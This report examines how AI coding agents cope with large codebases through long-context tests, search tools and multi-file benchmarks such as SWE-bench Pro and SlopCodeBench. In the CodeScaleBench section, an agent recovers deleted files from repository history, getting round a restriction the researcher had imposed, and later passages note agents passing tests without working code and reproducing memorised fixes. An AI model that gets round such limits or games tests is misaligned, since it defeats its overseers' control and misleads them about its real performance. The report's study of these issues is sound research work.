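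Newer models read long texts much better. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, gives results that Anthropic published in June 2026 for GraphWalks. This test fills the window with a list of connections between named points and asks the model to trace them. In the "parents" task, the model must name every point that leads directly to a given one, much as a programmer might ask which functions call a particular function. In the "BFS" (breadth-first search) task, it must follow connections outward over several steps. A score of 100 means the model listed all the right points and no wrong ones.

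| Task and length | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| BFS, 256,000 tokens | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| BFS, a million tokens | 68.1 | 79.4 |
| Parents, a million tokens | 83.3 | 97.5 |

Between 256,000 and a million tokens, Mythos 5 lost about an eighth of its GraphWalks BFS score and Opus 4.8 about a fifth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had lost nine tenths of its score on LongCodeBench. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, and the GraphWalks figures leave out any loss below 256,000 tokens, but most of the earlier drop seems to be gone. Models are still weak at following long chains of connections, which changes to a large program often require. Real code is probably harder than GraphWalks in one respect, because it doesn't state every connection explicitly.

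Anthropic has released newer models since June. In its launch announcement, the company says that Claude Fable 5, which belongs to the same class as Mythos 5, "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks and benefits from its own notes. Millions of tokens are more than the context window holds, so the claim is about the model working with notes and summaries, not about reading a whole project at once.

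### Three ways to search a repository

A large project doesn't fit in a model's context window, so an agent has to choose what to read. It can search by keyword, by meaning, or by following connections between pieces of code, but each method can miss a file that matters.

Text search, which programmers often do with a command called grep, finds every line that contains a given string or pattern. It is fast, needs no preparation and always reflects the current files. In the invoice example, a search for "round" found both the main calculation and the copy in the printing code. If the copy had been named "to_cents" instead, the search would have missed it.

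Text search can also return too much. Sourcegraph, a company that sells code-search tools, gives an example in its post *Why coding agents fail in large codebases*. In Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many computers, a search for "allocate" in one of the main folders returns 47 lines in no useful order. The function that the agent needs is mixed in with tests, comments and old code.

Search by meaning can find code that uses different words from the request. Qiu and colleagues describe the usual method. A program cuts the code into pieces, such as single functions, and a small model turns each piece into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The same model turns the agent's question into a vector q. The program then compares q with the vector c of each piece:

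similarity = (q · c) ÷ (|q| × |c|)

The result is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The agent gets the pieces with the highest values, perhaps the top five or ten.

A search about rounding invoices would probably find the function "to_cents". It might miss the accounting export, which depends on the rounding but doesn't resemble it, because the export's code mostly arranges figures in columns and sends them to another system. An agent that sees only ten results won't see a file that ranks eleventh. The vectors also go out of date whenever somebody edits the code, unless the program recalculates them.

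The third method uses a map of which code calls which. Software analyses the source much as a compiler does and links each name to its definition and to every place that uses it. For the Kubernetes function, the map gives one definition and 12 places that call it, instead of the 47 lines of text. For the invoice, it would lead from the calculation straight to the accounting export.

But the map would leave out the printing code, which has its own copy of the calculation and calls nothing in the original file. It can also miss connections that arise only while the program runs. Jiang and colleagues describe a failure in which one part of a program looked up another in a shared directory, and analysis of the source may not connect the two. A map of one repository also can't include a program that a customer runs, such as the wholesaler's.

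Good agents combine the methods, but they still have to decide when to stop searching, and search results don't show what is missing. A maintainer who remembers that the printing code has its own copy will keep looking until they find it.

### CodeScaleBench

*CodeScaleBench* (Jarmak, 2026) measures how much an agent gains from better search tools, using 370 tasks from more than 40 open-source repositories, including Kubernetes and Linux. Jarmak works for Sourcegraph, which has an interest in the result. The agent was Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

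The agent tried each task with two setups. In one, it had all the code on its own machine and standard tools, including text search. In the other, Jarmak removed the code from the machine and gave the agent 13 Sourcegraph tools, which offered text search, search by meaning and maps of the code. The experiment therefore compares two ways of reaching the same code and doesn't measure the effect of adding search tools to local files.

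Jarmak had tried that combination first, but the agent ignored the new tools. More forceful instructions made it use them, sometimes too much. When a repository was missing from the search service, the agent repeated failed searches until its context window was full. Removing the local code eventually solved the problem. At first, the agent worked out that it could recover the deleted files from the repository's history, but Jarmak discovered this by reading transcripts and prevented it.

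Across all tasks, the search tools raised the average score by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jarmak also grouped the tasks by the size of the codebase.

| Lines of code | Tasks | Score with local files | Score with search tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 400,000 | 3 | 0.850 | 0.770 | −0.080 |
| 400,000 to 2 million | 8 | 0.140 | 0.399 | +0.259 |
| 2 to 8 million | 48 | 0.521 | 0.483 | −0.037 |
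| 8 to 40 million | 166 | 0.489 | 0.544 | +0.055 |
| Over 40 million | 145 | 0.462 | 0.492 | +0.030 |

In a later post, Sourcegraph prints only the top two rows and concludes that agents with local tools begin to struggle at around 400,000 lines and that search tools help most just above that size. Those rows contain 11 of the 370 tasks. One task dropping from 0.8 to 0.56 would account for the loss in the smallest group, and two tasks going from complete failure to complete success would account for nearly all of the gain in the next.

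The other rows don't support a threshold either. With local files only, the agent scored 0.140 in the second group but about 0.5 in codebases many times larger. If size were the main obstacle, its scores should have kept falling. The eight tasks in the second group were probably hard for some other reason.

Jarmak is more cautious than the later post and treats differences below 0.05 as suspect. Among the 20 types of task, the clearest gains were in fixing bugs (+0.099), investigating incidents (+0.113) and security work (+0.106). These tasks often involve following a problem through many files, so it is plausible that better search helped.

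The search tools made a large difference on some tasks. One task was to find out how a mechanism for allocating resources affects other parts of Kubernetes, which has 1.4 million lines in 22,000 files. With local files, the agent followed one reference after another for 100 minutes and produced nothing. With the search tools, it finished in 89 seconds and scored 0.90. In another task, a change to a finance library called Strata affected seven files. The agent with local files changed two of them and scored 0.32, while the agent with search tools found all seven and scored 0.80. Sourcegraph chose these examples, and the small average gain means that the search tools made no difference or lowered the score on many other tasks.

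Sourcegraph argues that better models won't remove the problem, because the number of possible paths through a large codebase multiplies with every step. That is true of an agent that follows every reference, but a stronger model may be better at guessing which references to ignore, as a maintainer does. The experiment used only one small model, so it can't show whether a stronger one would do this.

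Jarmak's March post reported that the search tools made a task about 13% more expensive on average, while the later post reported that they made it 30% cheaper. Both reported that the agent worked about 38% faster with the tools.

Agents with the search tools reached 56% of the relevant files on average, compared with 33% for agents with local files, although the two averages cover different numbers of runs. Despite this large improvement, their score was only 0.035 higher. Jarmak found no significant correlation between how much better the search results were on a task and how much better the agent did on it. Finding the right code is necessary for many changes, but agents often fail after they have found it.

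### A test on private codebases

All the projects in CodeScaleBench are public, so a model may have seen some of their code in training. It has no such advantage with a company's private code. *'Serious questions' on AI coding drift as agents miss firms' own code* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test that DesignVerse ran on 15 private codebases from organisations in fields such as banking, aviation and defence. DesignVerse is a Romanian company that sells a system for supplying agents with company context. Each codebase is 15 to 20 years old and has more than a million lines, mostly in Ada, C++ or COBOL.

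DesignVerse tested whether two widely used coding agents, which it does not name, would use the organisation's own components. These are the approved pieces of code that its engineers reuse. Both agents had access to the full repository but no special instructions or additional documents. An agent failed a task if it invented a component that didn't exist, or chose a public one when the organisation had its own.

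The two agents used the internal components 55% to 59% of the time, compared with 92% for DesignVerse's system. When the agents got the same task repeatedly, they gave the same answer 61% to 69% of the time, while DesignVerse's system did so 97% of the time.

Access to the files was clearly not enough for the two agents. The published figures don't show whether the agents failed to find the internal components or found them and chose something else. A model may be more likely to use a public library that appears thousands of times in its training data than a private one it has just read about.

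However, some of the gap between 59% and 92% could come from DesignVerse's model or the way its system handles tasks, rather than from context. The system retrieved relevant code and business documents before each call, but it also ran on the company's own model. DesignVerse's chief executive, Andrei Manolache, told Constantin that the test "isn't a comparison of the same model with and without context". To isolate the effect of context, DesignVerse would have to rerun one of the two agents with the same documents and have engineers check whether the resulting code also works.

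## How well do agents make changes that span many files?

After finding the right code, an agent has to edit every part of the project that a change affects without breaking anything else. Researchers measure this with repository benchmarks, in which agents redo work that a project's own programmers have already finished.

### How a repository benchmark works

Most of these tests copy the design of SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023. They collected 2,294 issues that programmers had resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, they restored the repository to its state just before the fix and gave it to the agent with the text of the issue.

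OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests used to judge whether the agent has succeeded. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is resolved. Those in the second set are regression tests, which pass both before and after the real fix. The agent sees neither set and must pass every test to get credit for the task.

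This method takes little work because nobody has to read the agent's code. But the programmers wrote their tests for one particular solution, so a different solution that works just as well may fail the tests.

### A task from Open Library

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete example task from a harder successor to SWE-bench, built at the data company Scale AI. The example comes from Open Library, a non-profit project that aims to have a web page for every published book. Its program BookWorm looked up missing details, such as the author, on Amazon and in the database ISBNdb. When that failed, Open Library could end up with an entry titled only "Book 978...". The agent has to make BookWorm try Google Books as a fallback.

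This takes changes in at least four files. One lists the sources that the import system accepts, one contacts the outside services, one merges new details into existing records, and one imports books in batches. The agent also gets a list of requirements. The program may use Google Books only for a 13-digit ISBN that Amazon doesn't recognise, and only if the request has two settings switched on. If Google Books returns more than one book, the program must log a warning and save nothing. When it adds details to a record, it must add the new source and keep the old ones.

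Nobody could work out all these rules from the original request. People at Scale AI wrote them after studying the real change and its tests, so that agents wouldn't fail for lack of information. The list even gives the form of an internal web address. The benchmark therefore supplies some of the project context that a maintainer would already know, and mainly tests whether the agent can act on it.

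### Five tests in order of size

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The tasks call for small changes. The average SWE-bench fix alters 33 lines in 1.7 files, and Deng and colleagues count 161 tasks in the Verified set that need only one or two lines changed.

SWE-bench Pro leaves out changes of fewer than ten lines. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects, and the average fix changes 107 lines across 4.1 files. Scale AI has published 731 of the tasks. It keeps another 858 secret to check later whether models do well only on the public ones. The remaining 276 come from 18 private repositories bought from startups.

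*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on whole releases, using 48 upgrades of seven Python projects. The agent gets the release notes, with the text of any linked issues and pull requests, and has to turn the old version into the new one. The real upgrades changed an average of 611 lines in 21 files, and the agent's version has to pass an average of 874 tests.

*FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to rebuild features that have been removed from working programs. To create each task, the researchers ran the tests for an existing feature and recorded which functions they called. They then cut out the functions that only this feature needed and checked that the rest of the program still worked. Because this method doesn't replay a past change, it captures features that programmers built up over many pull requests. There are 200 tasks, and those set in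 an existing repository average 790 lines in 16 files.

The largest of the five is *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 115 upgrades of 17 projects in five programming languages, with a median change of about 3,700 lines in 51 files. It divides each upgrade into targets, typically five, with separate tests for each. One task comes from version 4.0 of Optuna, a program that tunes the settings of machine-learning models. The real upgrade took 164 days. The agent has two hours to reorganise one of the program's storage systems while keeping the old names working, and to make four other improvements.

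| Test | Tasks | Typical change | Best early score | Newer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 33 lines, 1.7 files | Under 10% (full SWE-bench, 2023) | 95.0% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 731 | 107 lines, 4.1 files | 23.3% (GPT-5, September 2025) | 93.0% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| SWE-EVO | 48 | 611 lines, 21 files | 39.6% (GLM-4.7, early 2026) | – |
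| FeatureBench | 200 | 790 lines, 16 files | 12.5% (GPT-5.1-Codex, February 2026) | – |
| RoadmapBench | 115 | 3,700 lines, 51 files | 39.1% (Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026) | – |

The newer scores come from Digital Applied (2026) and LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*, which collect published results. Anthropic did its own SWE-bench Pro testing and averaged five attempts. The test went from very hard to nearly solved within 14 months.

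The scores for the three larger tests come from models that their developers have since replaced. Given how much scores rose on SWE-bench Pro, neither 12.5% nor 39.1% should be treated as the limit of what agents can do in December 2026.

Some of the rise comes from looser limits on steps and spending rather than better models. The early SWE-bench Pro runs stopped after 50 steps or $2 of spending. Under those limits, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the public tasks. It solved 42.7% when Scale AI reran it for the *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard with a limit of 250 steps and no limit on cost.

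The harness can matter even more. Le and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's 25% as the best result on SWE-EVO, but their table shows GLM-4.7 at 39.6% (19 tasks) with one harness and 4.2% (two tasks) with another. Either GLM-4.7 depends heavily on the harness or something went wrong in one set of runs.

### Faulty tests and remembered solutions

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. It had examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59% of them.

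Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required details not specified in the task description. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The tests imported a new function called "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In other tasks, the tests covered extra changes that the description left out.

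OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers in training, which researchers call contamination. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. When another model prompted them to, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the human-written fixes, in some cases word for word.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model had already learned about this parameter in training. Its written reasoning mentions that Django, the web framework used in the task, might have added such a parameter around version 4.1.

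This makes today's scores hard to interpret. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the test. A model that scores 95% fails only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. Memory probably helped it pass them, though some of the expected names are guessable.

For SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI chose public projects with copyleft licences, which let anyone use the code but require modified versions to be distributed under the same licence. Scale AI argues that these licences create legal barriers to including the code in commercial training data. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. OpenAI recommended the test as a replacement. But after the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, it audited SWE-bench Pro for faults as well.

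RoadmapBench illustrates how much such faults can affect scores. Before publishing it, Xu and colleagues had agents try every task and checked whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. They repaired 45 of the 115 tasks, for example because a test checked something the instructions didn't mention. The repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 19.1% to 30.4%.

### What makes the larger tests harder?

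The tests differ in projects, descriptions and scoring as well as size, so a lower score on a larger test could have several causes. The most useful experiments keep the model and tasks the same and change only the information the agent gets.

| Change in information | Test | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the detailed requirements and function names | SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
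| Remove only the function names and formats | FeatureBench (30 tasks) | GPT-5.1-Codex | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Show the agent the hidden tests | FeatureBench (30 tasks) | GPT-5.1-Codex | 20.0% | 63.3% |
| Remove the linked issues and pull requests | SWE-EVO | GPT-5 | 20.8% | 16.7% |

GPT-5 solved only a third as many SWE-bench Pro tasks when the descriptions left out the detailed requirements. Deng and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the tests, which reject working solutions that use unexpected names. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often GPT-5 misunderstood what people wanted.

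The FeatureBench result with visible tests is more informative about the effect of size. The features were just as long and involved just as many files, but GPT-5.1-Codex solved 19 of the 30 tasks instead of six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 18 instead of three. The agents could make most of these changes once they had an exact description of the expected behaviour and a way to check their work. However, an agent that can read the tests may write code that passes them but doesn't work properly in other cases. Programmers also rarely have a complete set of tests for a feature before anyone has built it.

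The linked discussions in SWE-EVO are a type of project record. GPT-5 solved two more of the 48 tasks with them than without them, which is too small a difference to show how much they help.

DeepSWE also separates the effect of size from that of contamination. It has 113 tasks in 91 repositories, according to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), and its creators wrote new problems and solutions that were never added to the public projects. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that DeepSWE's requests are brief and its solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.5 still solved 70% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%.

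The same two models scored 58.6% and 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro in a June 2026 Anthropic comparison, reproduced on the website Wombatech. One model did better on the longer tasks and the other did worse. Long changes, short requests and unseen solutions together don't always lower the score, at least when people write the tests to accept many different solutions.

Agents also seem to do worse on private code than on public code. In the SWE-bench Pro paper, GPT-5 scores 25.9% on public code with tight run limits and 15.7% on private code, while Claude Opus 4.1 scores 22.7% and 17.8%. The paper contrasts scores below 20% on private code with scores above 40% on public code, but the higher scores come from runs with looser limits, which makes the gap look larger. The remaining gap may not come from unfamiliarity, because the startups' private projects could contain harder tasks.

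By 2026, results were mixed. According to Wombatech, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 45.9% on public code to 23.4% on private code, while its successor, Opus 4.6, lost only 4.8 points and scored 47.1%. If those figures are right, most of the gap between public and private code disappeared in one model release. An improvement that large is surprising, and different settings might explain part of it.

The size of a change is the hardest factor to isolate. Zhou and colleagues compared their FeatureBench test with SWE-bench Verified, using only projects that appear in both. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the SWE-bench tasks and 5.2% of the FeatureBench ones. Unfamiliar projects can't explain that gap, since both sets of tasks came from the same projects. But the FeatureBench tasks also have much longer descriptions and about seven times as many new tests to pass, so we can't attribute the whole gap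 to the number of lines or files.

The surrounding project doesn't seem to be the main obstacle in FeatureBench either. In some of its tasks, the agent gets no repository and builds the feature from scratch. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 8.8% of these, compared with 11.4% of the tasks in an existing repository. Codebase size also can't explain most of the failures on SWE-EVO, whose projects average 78,000 lines. At ten tokens a line, that is about 780,000 tokens, which would fit in the largest current context windows.

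Another part of the fall comes from needing to get every part of a change right. An agent that gets each part right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get all five parts of a change right only 59% of the time. On RoadmapBench, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 69% of the work, weighted by difficulty, but finished only 39% of the upgrades. If its failures had been spread at random, it would have finished about 16% of the upgrades, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain ones.

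Larger upgrades were harder. Claude Opus solved 48% of the tasks with the fewest changed files, 19% of those with the most, and 15% of those with seven or more targets. Similarly, Le and colleagues found that the upgrades no model solved had an average of 14.8 linked pull requests, compared with 1.7 for the easiest group. Since lines, files and targets tend to increase together, neither result shows which of them makes upgrades harder.

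### How the agents failed

When Claude Opus 4.5 failed on FeatureBench, its code most often crashed because it used a name that the program couldn't find. Zhou and colleagues explain that the agent would change one file without adding the matching reference in another. It also guessed how a function in another file worked instead of opening the file, though it had access to the information it needed in both cases.

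Xu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort 3,603 failed RoadmapBench targets by cause. In 39% of them, the code ran but did the wrong thing. In 28% it failed to build, so the program couldn't start, and in 23% part of the feature was missing. Stronger models rarely made the cruder errors. Only 4% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures were build errors, while 55% were wrong behaviour. The error one would most expect in a change across many files, wrongly connecting parts that work separately, was fairly uncommon, at about 7% of failures across all the models.

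GPT-5-mini classified GPT-5's failures on SWE-EVO and attributed over 60% of them to misreading or ignoring the release notes. No person has checked those labels. For RoadmapBench, people checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 88% of them.

On SWE-bench Pro, changing the wrong file accounted for only 5% of the incorrect solutions that Claude Opus 4.1 submitted and 9% of those from GPT-5.

### Coherence collapse

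Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, studied this more closely at Amazon and Monash University. They analysed 16,758 runs by seven models in three harnesses and compared each run with the human fix. For every run, they calculated what share of the right code the agent had reached:

recall = items in the human fix that the agent reached ÷ all items in the human fix

They did this for the files the agent opened, the functions it read, and the functions it changed. They assigned each failed run to the first of these stages at which recall was below one half. If recall was at least one half at all three stages, the agent had changed the right functions but written the wrong code. The table shows where GPT-5's failed runs went wrong on SWE-bench Verified and on PolyBench Verified, a test with 382 tasks in four programming languages.

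| Where the run went wrong | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't open enough of the right files | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Opened them but missed the right functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Read the right functions but changed others | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Changed the right functions, but incorrectly | 68.1% | 31.2% |

The paper's main finding is that capable models usually fail after reaching the right code. This holds in the left-hand column, and four other capable models had similar figures. On PolyBench, however, only 21% to 33% of the five models' failures came after they had reached the right code, and GPT-5 failed mostly because it never found it.

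SWE-bench Verified may make finding code look easier than it is. The average fix involved only 1.4 files, and models may remember where some of the fixes belong. Finding the right code could still be a serious problem when the change is larger and the project is less familiar.

The researchers also measured how much it helps an agent to know where the relevant code is. Each time GPT-5 opened a file that the human fix had changed, they sent it a message confirming that the file mattered. With these hints, which a maintainer could easily give, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 66.0% to 70.6%, but most of the failures remained. In Jarmak's comparison of search tools, agents with better access to the right files also improved only a little.

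For one of the three harnesses, Kim and colleagues then examined the 914 failures on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had changed the right functions. They classed 40% of these as "coherence collapse", meaning the agent reached the right code and then abandoned or damaged its own progress. In 266 runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived in the final version. In another 97, it wrote something close to the human fix and later overwrote or spoiled it.

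In five runs, the agent wrote exactly the same fix as the human, then destroyed it. The researchers recovered these five versions, and all of them passed the tests. A harness that saved each version and kept one that passed the existing tests might have prevented some of these losses.

But five runs are only 0.3% of the roughly 1,600 failures in this part of the study, and the 97 near misses are 6%. The 266 runs with repeated edits are more ambiguous, because an agent that tries and discards three wrong ideas has not necessarily lost a good one. The evidence that agents ruin nearly finished solutions is therefore solid, but it explains only a small share of the failures.

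Coherence collapse made up 22% of these failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 64% in the longest. Nearly all of the increase came from repeated edits. Agents spoiled a nearly correct fix about as often in short runs as in long ones, so a full context window can't be the main reason for that mistake.

### What these tests leave out

Every task starts from a well-maintained repository. For RoadmapBench, Xu and colleagues accepted only projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub (a measure of popularity), regular releases, and release notes that explained the changes in plain language. Each task also includes a working copy of the project in which the tests can run. An agent at a company may instead find outdated documentation, broken tests, and code that another agent left the week before.

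The task also ends as soon as the tests pass. The agent never has to extend its own code later, and no maintainer decides whether the code is good enough to merge.

A benchmark made from the invoice change would probably be easier than the real job. If the company's programmers had written a test to check that invoices already sent keep their totals, the benchmark's creators would have put that rule in the description. Without such a test, an agent could raise those totals by a cent and still get full marks. The agent could also break the wholesaler's program without failing any test, because that program runs on another company's computers.

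## What happens to a codebase as agents keep extending it?

A change that passes its tests becomes part of the code that the next change builds on. Each session starts without memory of earlier ones, so an agent treats its own earlier work much as it would treat someone else's.

In 2026, several research groups measured what happens when agents make many changes in a row this way. All found that mistakes accumulate, but they disagree about whether the agents' untidy code is the cause.

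### SlopCodeBench

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents write small programs from scratch and then repeatedly extend them. The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent reads a description of what the program must now do and changes the code to match. The agent starts each checkpoint in a new session, with only the files from the previous one.

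The descriptions cover what a user can observe, such as the commands the program accepts and the output it prints. They leave the internal design to the agent, which never sees the tests.

One of the problems, code-search, asks for a tool that searches through source code.

| Checkpoint | New requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Find exact text or text patterns in Python files |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too |
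| 3 | Match the structure of code, with placeholders for its parts |
| 4 | Select particular kinds of code and correct matches automatically |
| 5 | Search Go, Rust and Java files too |

An agent can pass the first checkpoint most quickly by assuming throughout the program that every file is in Python. It must then track down those assumptions at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. If it had kept all language-specific code in one place, it could add each new language there.

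The third checkpoint can force a change to a more basic design choice, how the tool searches code. A rule can now match every comparison of an expression with itself, written "$X == $X", where $X stands for any expression. To find these, the tool has to identify where each expression begins and ends, which plain text search can't do reliably when brackets are nested. A tool built around text search therefore has to have its core rewritten.

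Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* rates this problem as easy. But SlopCodeBench's post *slop code bench*, which covers an early version of the test, reports that almost every agent passed the first two checkpoints. The third required structural matching, and no agent passed it or any later checkpoint. Those runs used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2, which are now old.

The first description contains no sign that structure will matter later, so a human programmer could easily make the same choice. But the maintainer of a real project often has some idea of what users will ask for next. An agent that gets one request at a time lacks this part of the project's context.

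### Why one early mistake counts so often

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and scored every checkpoint in three ways.

| Score | Tests that must pass | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | All tests for this checkpoint and every earlier one | 14.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| Isolated | All tests for this checkpoint's new requirements | 28.1% (GPT-5.5) |
| Core | Only tests of behaviour that the description states or shows | 67.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

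No model got through all the checkpoints of even one problem. GPT-5.5's strict score amounts to 29 of the 196 checkpoints.

A low strict score doesn't mean that most of the program is broken, because a single unrepaired mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. Suppose an agent gets one detail wrong at the second of five checkpoints, never fixes it and does everything else perfectly. Its strict score is 20%, because only the first checkpoint counts, while its isolated score is 80%. The agent is unlikely to notice the mistake, since the tests are hidden and the next description is about something else.

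Agents also got worse at the new requirements, so carried-over mistakes don't explain the whole decline. The core score fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a problem, and the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold. But later requirements may be harder in themselves, as in code-search, and when an agent crashed partway through a problem, the researchers counted all the remaining checkpoints as failures. SlopCodeBench has no runs in which an agent starts a late checkpoint from well-written human code, so it can't show how much of the decline comes from the agent's own earlier work.

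Newer models have improved only a little. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, GPT-6 Astra has a strict score of 16.3% and an isolated score of 31.6%, compared with 14.3% and 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.3% and 29.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. Under the strict rule, GPT-6 Astra passed only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5. Progress on SWE-bench Pro was much faster. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

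### How to measure untidy code

Besides correctness, Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of untidiness. The first, which they call erosion, occurs when an agent keeps adding special cases to an already complicated function instead of reorganising the code.

They start from cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure of how many separate paths lead through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop typically adds one. They combine this with the function's length to get its "mass":

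mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

For example, a program might have one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and ten functions with 9 lines and a complexity of 2 each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. Each small one has a mass of 2 × 3 = 6, so the ten total 60. Erosion is 200 ÷ 260, or 77%.

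The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that nearly duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as naming a value that the program uses only once.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and read the options itself. It handled seven of them with separate pairs of nearly identical branches, although one helper function would have covered all seven.

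### Comparison with human projects

To find out whether this is normal, the researchers took the same measurements in 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks.

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

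The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in the 473 repositories. Only 18 of those repositories were more verbose than the agents' average. Their popularity made little difference, since hobby projects and projects with over 10,000 stars had similar averages.

The comparison of how fast the code got worse is less certain. A step for an agent is a checkpoint, which adds a whole set of requirements. A step for a human project is the interval between randomly sampled commits (recorded changes), with up to 30 commits sampled per project. These steps may involve very different amounts of work. The human projects also had reviewers and years of cleanup, while the agents were told only to satisfy the description. The researchers chose the patterns for verbosity partly by looking at wasteful code that agents write, so that measure may catch agents' bad habits better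 than people's. The erosion measure doesn't have this problem.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison, between model and human solutions to the same tasks. On tasks the models solved, code from 15 of 20 models followed surface conventions, such as line length and naming, better than the human code did. But code from all 20 scored worse than the human code on the maintainability index, an older measure that takes complexity into account.

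### Does it help to ask for tidy code?

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two sets of instructions on three OpenAI models. One listed bad habits to avoid, and the other required the agent to write a plan before any code.

The list of bad habits made the code much tidier, cutting average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4. But the improvement came mostly from the code starting out better. It still got worse from one checkpoint to the next in every case except GPT-5.4 with the list.

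The tidier programs didn't work better. With the list, GPT-5.5's strict score dropped from 14.8% (29 checkpoints) to 9.2% (18 checkpoints), GPT-5.4's dropped slightly, and GPT-5.3-Codex's stayed the same. When the models planned first, all three strict scores dropped. The two sets of instructions raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average.

Agents can reduce erosion more when they get measurements as they work. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), a reminder about complexity lowered erosion on SlopCodeBench, and giving the agents complexity measurements removed nearly all of the rest. Much of this reduction came from splitting functions. When the researchers merged every function used only once back into its caller, only 8% to 18% of the difference remained for three of the models.

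In the worked example, an agent could split the function with a complexity of 20 into four functions with a complexity of about 6 each. None would be above 10, so erosion would fall from 77% to zero, although the program would make all the same decisions as before. The shorter functions may well be easier to read, but an arbitrary split would lower the score just as much as a useful one.

### Long series of changes to existing projects

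The programs in SlopCodeBench are new and fairly small. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test first released as EvoClaw, has agents continue seven established open-source projects in five programming languages. It uses 98 goals, called milestones, reconstructed from the projects' histories, with a series of 9 to 23 for each project. A milestone changes 27 files on average and becomes available once the agent has finished the ones it depends on. The agent works on its own version of the project throughout, whereas every upgrade in SWE-EVO starts from the developers' code.

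They scored each milestone on two things. Recall is the share of the new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares the tests it fixes with the tests it breaks:

precision = (fixed + 1) ÷ (fixed + broken + 1)

The milestone's score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that fixes 15 of 20 new tests but breaks 60 old ones has a recall of 75%, a precision of 21% and a score of 33%.

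When agents did each milestone separately, starting from the developers' code, the best models scored over 80%. When they had to build on their own work, the best score was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The drop was especially large in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 93% to 21%.

Orlanski and colleagues call the fall from 80% to 38% a drop in pass rates, but these scores give partial credit. When every test had to pass, no model completed more than 13.4% of the milestones in the continuous runs. Most of the completed milestones came early in the series and depended on little earlier work.

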